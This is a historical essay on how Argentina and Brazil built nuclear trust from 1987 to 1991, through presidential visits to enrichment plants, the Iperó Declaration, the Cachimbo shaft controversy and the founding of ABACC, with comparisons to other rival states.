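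The declaration the presidents signed at Viedma on 17 July 1987 added little to the visit. They called the visit a landmark in mutual confidence, praised the working group and the exchange of information, noted progress on the "legal and technical aspects" of cooperation, and welcomed the involvement of companies. Mallea and Spektor write in their introduction to the transcript that the presidents also agreed to curb secrecy, but the declaration contains no such pledge and does not mention inspections or future visits to enrichment plants.

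### Advance notice from Brazil, September 1987

Brazil had its own news to deliver seven weeks later. Sarney telephoned Alfonsín on 2 September to say that an envoy was coming, and Ricupero flew to Buenos Aires the next day in an air force plane with a letter. Sarney chose him, rather than someone from the foreign ministry, to make the message personal. The letter told Alfonsín that Brazil had learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges, and that Sarney would announce it on 4 September. (Some later accounts date the announcement to 27 September, but Alfonsín's written reply of 4 September refers to it as taking place that day.)

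The Brazilian Embassy in Buenos Aires' *Cable on Ambassador Rubens Ricupero's Meetings with President Alfonsín* (1987) reports that Alfonsín interrupted his reading of the letter to express his joy, said he was "proud as a Latin American", and asked whether he could publish it after the announcement. Ricupero telephoned Sarney, who agreed. The Brazilian ambassador who wrote the cable had an obvious reason to report that his president's gesture had gone well, but Alfonsín's written reply was also warm. He wrote that he was convinced of Brazil's peaceful purposes and pointed out that the two countries had now mastered the world's main enrichment techniques between them.

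The gesture disclosed as little as Argentina's letter of 1983, since Brazil was giving Alfonsín a day's notice of something the whole world would soon know. But as the Argentine diplomat Jorge Sábato pointed out to Ricupero that evening, the notice gave his government time to prepare for the public reaction. Alfonsín was able to offer congratulations, whereas he might have had to sound alarmed if he had learned from the newspapers that Brazil could enrich uranium.

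Ricupero thought the announcement also helped persuade the reluctant parts of the nuclear establishment to accept limits. He said this had been very difficult while Brazilians believed they were behind Argentina, but now it was "as if we had tied the game", and both sides could stop. This explanation is more plausible for politicians and the public than for the nuclear establishment, whose leaders already knew that the centrifuges were running. Still, the announcement made it harder for those leaders to argue in public that Brazil needed to catch up. If Ricupero is right, trust between the presidents was not enough, and Brazil also had to feel equal before it would accept controls.

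### Aramar and the Iperó Declaration, April 1988

Sarney returned Alfonsín's invitation on 8 April 1988, when the two presidents inaugurated the navy's centre at Aramar and started the first unit of its enrichment plant. (Some accounts wrongly place this visit at Resende in 1986 or date it to 1998.) Argentina had shown Pilcaniyeu more than three years after announcing that it could enrich uranium, while Brazil showed Aramar on the day it opened. Alfonsín therefore saw the plant before it could have built up any stock of enriched uranium, although the navy had already been running centrifuges at IPEN for several years.

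The Argentines had doubted that the Brazilian navy would agree to the visit, and Ornstein was still curious about it in 2012. Castro Neves told him that neither the navy minister nor Othon Luiz Pereira da Silva, who managed the programme, had objected, though some naval engineers disliked the idea of Argentines looking at their work. Spektor (2015), in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, offers a likely reason. The navy had won the struggle for money and authority by arguing for a nuclear-powered submarine and against nuclear weapons, so a visit that presented Aramar as peaceful suited its case.

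The presidents signed the Iperó Declaration the same day. It opens with their "inalienable right to develop, without restrictions" peaceful nuclear programmes, and continues in four parts:

- They declared their satisfaction with progress since Foz, singled out Protocols 11 and 17, and welcomed joint work on safeguards techniques, safety and fast reactors. The aim of this work was to coordinate the two programmes, mainly in supplying equipment and materials.
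- They underlined that visits and exchanges of information had strengthened confidence, that the two countries agreed completely on the main international nuclear issues, and that other Latin American countries could join in.
- They emphasised the importance of the two presidential visits and of the technical visits that went with them, and called the plants proof of what both nations could do with their own resources.
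- They decided to expand visits and exchanges so that each side would know more about the other's programme, and to turn the joint working group into a standing committee.

Only the last part contained a new commitment. The committee would meet every 120 days, alternately in Argentina and Brazil, to discuss any nuclear topic of mutual interest, and could hold extra meetings. In the IAEA's English translation, its job is to "propose and co-ordinate" initiatives. The Spanish text sent to the United Nations in *Carta de fecha 10 de mayo de 1988 dirigida al Secretario General* (Nogueira-Batista and Delpech, 1988) uses *emprender* ("to undertake"), which suggests a more active body. Paulo Nogueira Batista, who signed the letter for Brazil, had explained in 1976 why Brazil did not want a joint declaration with Argentina.

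Balbino credits the Iperó meeting with progress on safeguards and opening the way to new discussion of the Tlatelolco treaty and an agreement with the IAEA. This interprets the declaration in light of later events. In it, the presidents mentioned safeguards only as a field of technical cooperation and did not mention Tlatelolco.

Replacing the working group with a standing committee also changed less than the new name suggests. Ornstein, who sat on both bodies, said that members "practically did not notice the change", apart from clearer objectives and a more formal structure. Saracho recalled that the working group had already been meeting about every four months. The presidents' rule that the committee meet every 120 days therefore formalized an existing practice, though the committee soon began meeting less often.

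The visits continued for the rest of the year. In November 1988 Argentina hosted again and showed Sarney its unfinished reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, which opened the plutonium side of its programme to Brazil as well.

But Alfonsín and Sarney never agreed on mutual inspections, which Argentina had proposed in 1985. Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agreed to them in November 1990, and ABACC followed. This is a problem for Wheeler's argument, because trust between two men should have mattered less once both had left office. Ornstein credited the Argentine diplomats and CNEA technicians who kept their posts when Menem took over and continued nuclear cooperation while economic policy changed.

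## How much the two sides feared each other, and whether other rivals could follow the same steps

Some historians think Alfonsín and Sarney had little mistrust to overcome. On this view, neither government expected the other to have a bomb soon, so neither faced a security dilemma. If so, their success is weak evidence that the same steps would work between rivals who fear each other a great deal.

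### Why neither side expected a bomb

Argentina sought full technological independence and resisted the non-proliferation treaties, which led many observers to assume that it wanted a bomb. Hymans (2009) disputes that inference in *Argentina's nuclear ambition*. Wrobel argues in *Brazil, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Latin America as a Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* that Brazil's main motive was also peaceful, although its programme had a military side. Brazil's leaders saw advanced technology as a way to raise the country's international standing.

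Mallea and colleagues also conclude that the two countries were not in a security dilemma. That conclusion carries some weight because Wheeler, one of the editors, had co-written a book on the security dilemma and wanted to learn from the Rio conference how the two countries had defused their rivalry.

Brazil's reaction to Argentina's 1983 enrichment announcement is good evidence for this view. Castro Neves told the conference that a diplomat at the Brazilian embassy in Buenos Aires had studied the electricity supply at Pilcaniyeu and found too little power to run the compressors, so Argentina could not enrich uranium on a significant scale. This was reassuring about the next year or two but less so about the longer term, since the CIA estimated that the full plant would need only about 9.5 megawatts, which Argentina could presumably have supplied. Brazil's intelligence service had been similarly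 calm in 1982, when it called Argentina the Third World's strongest candidate to join the nuclear powers but concluded that Argentina was not building a bomb at the time.

Argentina was no more alarmed about Brazil than Brazil was about Argentina. According to Spektor, the Argentines knew that Brazil's parallel programme was small and that the three armed services were competing for its money. This let them practise what he calls "strategic patience", pressing Brazil for openness while accepting that it would move slowly. By 1984 Argentine military academies had stopped teaching that Brazil was the most likely enemy in a regional war.

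Both sides had been more worried in the 1970s. After India's 1974 nuclear test, President Geisel told colleagues that Argentina might test a bomb "in a not too distant future", according to minutes reported by MercoPress (2013). He wanted Brazil to master peaceful nuclear explosions, partly because the technology would let it build a weapon if needed. Argentines had feared an invasion. Stuenkel (2015), in *How Brazil and Argentina overcame their nuclear rivalry*, quotes an Argentine at the Rio conference who said his countrymen had expected a Brazilian army to stroll into Buenos Aires. Argentina had kept three border provinces undeveloped to serve as a no man's land. The third view therefore fits the 1980s better than the 1970s.

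American analysts worried more than Argentina or Brazil did. In September 1982, they warned that if either country built a nuclear device, the other might rush to get its own, according to Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015).

### The alarms of 1985 and 1986

Brazil had a project for nuclear explosives. In February 1985, a month before the military left power, General Danilo Venturini, the secretary-general of the National Security Council, sent President Figueiredo the secret *Guidelines for the Autonomous Brazilian Nuclear Program* (Venturini, 1985). He proposed continuing the parallel programme and listed "nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes" among its aims. The air force was responsible for the explosives, under a project called Solimões, while CNEN was to work on separating plutonium.

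This is hard to reconcile with the finding that Brazil's leaders never approved a weapons option, unless one takes the word "peaceful" at face value. But the air force does not seem to have got far. In *Brazil's Changing Nuclear Goals*, a December 1985 estimate from the Director of Central Intelligence, American analysts reported some theoretical work on spheres of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. They found no sign of the conventional-explosives work that a bomb also needs, and thought Brazil could not have a device ready to test before 1990.

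The Argentines had other reasons to worry that year. In late August the Brazilian press reported that the army minister, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, favoured building a bomb. According to the Wilson Center, the Argentine ambassador, Rafael Vázquez, asked to see the foreign minister about it, and several parts of the Brazilian government then declared that they opposed one.

On 10 October, seven weeks before the presidents met at Foz do Iguaçu, a Brazilian military aircraft bound for Puerto Montt in Chile left its route and flew over Pilcaniyeu twice. Mallea and colleagues describe planes on two occasions, but the Wilson Center's account of a single flight is probably more accurate because it summarises the secret Argentine note on the incident. The flight suggests that someone in the Brazilian air force was not satisfied with the embassy's study of the electricity supply. Mallea and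 colleagues think the flight may have made Alfonsín keener to reassure Brazil at Foz.

The most serious alarm came on 8 August 1986, when Folha de S.Paulo's *Serra Do Cachimbo May Be Nuclear Test Site* (1986) reported that contractors had just finished a shaft 320 metres deep and a metre wide on a military range in the Amazon. It added that the armed forces expected to have a test area ready there in 1991. Sarney replied that no document about this had ever reached his desk.

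Brazil soon gave Argentina an unsigned note saying that the shafts were for nuclear waste. Saracho, at the Argentine foreign ministry, said relations were so good that "we did not ask for more". The explanation was already doubtful, because a geologist who had studied the area for ten years had told the newspaper that water seeped through the rock, which made it unsuitable for storing waste.

The explanation was also false. Sarney admitted in 2005 that he had misled the public (MercoPress 2005). He said he had ordered officials to seal the site and say it was for waste, because the truth would have looked like a nuclear race with Argentina. The order to seal it may not have been carried out. In September 1990 his successor, Fernando Collor, threw a shovelful of cement into a 320-metre-deep hole at Cachimbo, presumably the same shaft, still open four years later.

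It is less clear that the shafts could have been used for a test. Mark Hibbs, a journalist who covered the nuclear industry for decades, interviewed former Brazilian officials for Arms Control Wonk's *Looking Back at Brazil's Boreholes* (2014). They told him that the holes were crooked, had water at the bottom and contained no cables for instruments. One called them "in effect, a hoax" and said officers had drilled them to show progress and win money for their projects. These officials had served civilian governments that wanted to play down the military's work, but the condition of the holes does fit their explanation.

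Competition for money may also explain some of the talk about an Argentine bomb. The American estimate of December 1985 reported that some Brazilian officers believed Argentina had built nuclear weapons or could already build them. Mallea and colleagues found similar statements in the archives, but officers usually made them when arguing that Brazil needed its own weapons programme. An officer could believe in the Argentine threat and still use it to argue for funding. A neighbour who heard such a statement could not tell whether it reflected fear or a budget dispute.

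None of these alarms set off a spiral. After each one, Argentina asked for an explanation or offered more openness, and did not start building a bomb. Enrichment came closest to a spiral. The American analysts judged that Argentina's 1983 announcement had "greatly spurred" the Brazilians, though Brazil's programme dated from 1979, so the announcement can only have sped it up. Mallea and colleagues agree that Brazil redoubled its efforts, but they regard this as a contest over technology that never spread to security. The two are hard to separate, because better enrichment brings a country closer to a bomb whatever its motive.

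### How far to trust the retired negotiators

Much of the evidence that neither side feared the other comes from diplomats and officials who helped negotiate the rapprochement. Mallea and colleagues warn that these negotiators had a reason to play down the tension. Both foreign ministries still use the success of their cooperation to argue that they do not need more intrusive international controls, and that argument is stronger if the cooperation was always smooth.

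The choice of witnesses may also have biased the account. The Brazilians at the conference were all career diplomats, although Castro Neves had worked for the National Security Council. Nobody attended from CNEN or from the Brazilian armed services, where suspicion of Argentina was strongest. Ornstein, of CNEA, remembered only "some bewilderment" in Argentina over Cachimbo. By contrast, nobody at a 1996 workshop in Israel challenged the claim that the shafts had seriously worried officials and scientists in both countries.

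The two governments' actions are better evidence of fear than their officials' memories. Argentina went ahead with the protocols of December 1986 four months after the Cachimbo story, and opened Pilcaniyeu to Brazil the following July. A government that expected a Brazilian bomb would probably have insisted on seeing the shafts first. The third view is therefore right that fear was low, but "no security dilemma" is too strong if it means there was nothing to worry about, because Brazil had an explosives project and its president misled Argentina about the site.

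Unlike Hymans, Mallea and colleagues think that leaders on both sides chose to trust each other when they could have done otherwise, and they do not claim that cooperation was bound to happen. They also admit that they do not know how Brazil would have reacted to a plant that could enrich uranium on an industrial scale.

### What the steps left open in April 1988

When Alfonsín left Aramar, the two countries had still not agreed on mutual inspections, safeguards for their enrichment plants or an end to peaceful nuclear explosions. Each government had promised that its aims were peaceful, but the other had no regular way to check.

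The visits also left out the most worrying work. At Aramar, Alfonsín saw the navy's centrifuges, the part of Brazil's programme that was easiest to justify on civilian and naval grounds. Venturini's guidelines had assigned the explosives to the air force and the plutonium reactor to the army.

In October 1988 Brazil adopted a new constitution that allowed nuclear activity only for peaceful purposes and with the approval of Congress. This constrained the armed forces but did not rule out nuclear explosions, because Brazil still held that an explosion could be peaceful. In November the two presidents signed a declaration at Ezeiza that envisaged joint work on fast reactors and supplies for each other's power stations. According to Balbino, neither country had the money, and the plans got no further.

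The binding commitments came under new presidents. Carlos Menem took office in Argentina in 1989 and Collor in Brazil in March 1990. Collor appointed a new head of CNEN, José Luiz de Santana Carvalho, who helped dismantle the parallel programme. In September 1990 Collor staged the ceremony at Cachimbo and then renounced peaceful nuclear explosions in a speech at the United Nations.

On 28 November 1990 Menem and Collor met at Foz do Iguaçu and agreed to set up a common system for accounting for all their nuclear material, with inspections of each other's plants. They would then negotiate safeguards with the IAEA on that basis and take steps to bring the Tlatelolco treaty fully into force for both countries. In July 1991 they created ABACC to run the system, with inspectors from each country checking the other's plants. A four-party agreement that December added the IAEA's own inspections.

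Without the earlier steps, the two governments could hardly have gone from a declaration to a working treaty in eight months. The standing committee already existed, and engineers from both countries had worked together on safeguards techniques.

But the earlier steps do not explain why Brazil accepted mutual inspections when it did. Argentina had proposed them five years earlier, and relations had improved since then, but Brazil agreed only after Collor took office, within nine months of his inauguration. The biggest change was in the Brazilian president's position at home. Sarney had depended on the army, while Collor had won a direct election and wanted to bring the military under control. Collor also wanted foreign investment, and Balbino attributes both countries' acceptance of outside controls mainly to foreign pressure. This suggests that the chief obstacle in the 1980s was resistance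 inside Brazil's nuclear establishment, and that more trust between the presidents would not have removed it.

Sarney, however, denies that the military pressed him and says that Brazil avoided inspections to hide how far behind it was, as Fleck reports in *Argentina estava dez anos à frente na questão nuclear, diz ex-presidente*. Embarrassment may have played a part, but it is unlikely to have been the only reason. Castro Neves remembered each agency refusing safeguards on its own projects, and a former president has an obvious reason to deny that the military told him what to do.

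ABACC did not end all suspicion. Spektor cites a 2009 American cable in which Argentine officials considered what they would do if Brazil left the agency or became able to build a bomb. They said Argentina would show its own abilities with an advanced peaceful project, and suggested a nuclear-powered icebreaker.

### The sequence as a model

The Argentine and Brazilian steps can be written as advice to other rivals:

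1. Settle the loudest dispute first, as the two countries did with the dam.
2. Tell the rival about a sensitive achievement before telling the world.
3. Open sensitive sites, but keep manufacturing secrets back.
4. Meet on a fixed schedule.
5. Leave inspections until last.

Nobody planned this sequence, and inspections came last only because Brazil refused them at the start. Fleck quotes a Brazilian foreign ministry paper from November 1985 that recommended a working group to counter any more concrete Argentine suggestion. The group was thus first meant to avoid inspections, though it later helped prepare for them. The order may still be a good one, since the working group gave Brazil something it could accept, but the case does not show that two willing governments would have failed if they had started with inspections.

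The sequence resembles graduated reciprocation, a strategy the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed in 1962. One side announces a series of small conciliatory steps and carries them out on schedule, even if the rival does not respond at once. It invites the rival to do the same but does not bargain over each step. It keeps enough strength to defend itself and makes larger gestures if the rival reciprocates.

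Alfonsín's invitation to Pilcaniyeu fits Osgood's strategy well. He set no condition, Argentina gave up no capability, and Brazil felt obliged to respond. But he never announced a series of steps, and nearly four years passed between Argentina's advance notice of 1983 and Brazil's. The gestures also disclosed nuclear activities without limiting them. Osgood's strategy allows for restraint, such as President Kennedy's announcement in June 1963 that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Argentina and Brazil offered each other no comparable restraint before 1990.

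Theories of costly signalling help to explain why some of Argentina's and Brazil's gestures mattered more than others. Suppose a government gains *g* from being trusted, but loses *p* by making a gesture if it is peaceful and *b* if it is secretly building a bomb. When *p* < *g* < *b*, only a peaceful government benefits overall from making the gesture, so the gesture distinguishes the two kinds of government.

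Suppose, using invented numbers, that Brazil thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Argentina is building a bomb. A peaceful government and a bomb-building one would both happily give a day's notice of a public announcement, so the notice leaves the chance at 20 per cent. But suppose a peaceful government would be 75 per cent likely to invite Brazil to its enrichment plant, and a bomb-building one only 25 per cent likely. After an invitation, the chance falls to (0.2 × 0.25) ÷ (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75), or about 8 per cent.

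The calculation assumes that the visitors see the place where bomb work would be done. If a government hides that work elsewhere, it risks little by allowing a tour, and the visitors should hardly change their minds. This was the weakness of the Aramar visit. ABACC reduces the problem because it covers all the nuclear material each country declares, although its inspectors are much less able to find an undeclared plant.

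### The conditions that helped

Argentina and Brazil shared a grievance against the NPT and American export controls. Spektor argues that Brazil opened up to Argentina largely to resist pressure to join the treaty. Each side could therefore present concessions to its neighbour as a defence of national independence.

The two countries were also roughly equal in nuclear technology. Argentina led in power reactors and Brazil soon had the better enrichment method, so neither could expect to win a nuclear race easily, and neither had to negotiate from a hopeless position.

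Tight budgets mattered less at first than one might expect. In December 1985 American analysts reported that Brazil had severely cut its safeguarded power programme but none of the military's nuclear projects. Money became a stronger argument for restraint under Menem and Collor, who had both promised to control inflation.

Immature technology probably helped most. Brazil was at least four or five years away from a nuclear device, so Argentina could accept a poor explanation for Cachimbo and still have time to react if it was wrong. A government whose rival could build a bomb in weeks would take a much bigger risk by accepting such an explanation.

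### Other rivals

Wheeler began his research hoping to find lessons for other countries whose rivals are mastering enrichment or reprocessing. The 1996 workshop took the Argentine and Brazilian experience to Israel, and a research centre at Nagasaki University has since asked for a study of ABACC. Mallea and colleagues are cautious about applying the lessons elsewhere, and leave open whether they hold where the two sides are enemies rather than just rivals.

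India and Pakistan share some of the conditions that helped Argentina and Brazil. Both reject the NPT as unfair, and their arsenals are of broadly similar size. But they have fought several wars, have not settled their dispute over Kashmir, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Their one similar step is a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites, under which they have exchanged lists of those sites every January since 1992. The exchange has survived repeated crises, which suggests that disclosure on a fixed schedule can work without much trust. It has not led to tours of enrichment plants or to mutual inspections.

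The Middle East is a harder case because Israel has nuclear weapons, which it does not acknowledge, and its neighbours have none. Mutual inspections would require Israel to reveal its arsenal, while its neighbours would mostly be confirming commitments they had already made under the NPT. Argentina and Brazil could open their plants on equal terms because neither had nuclear weapons.
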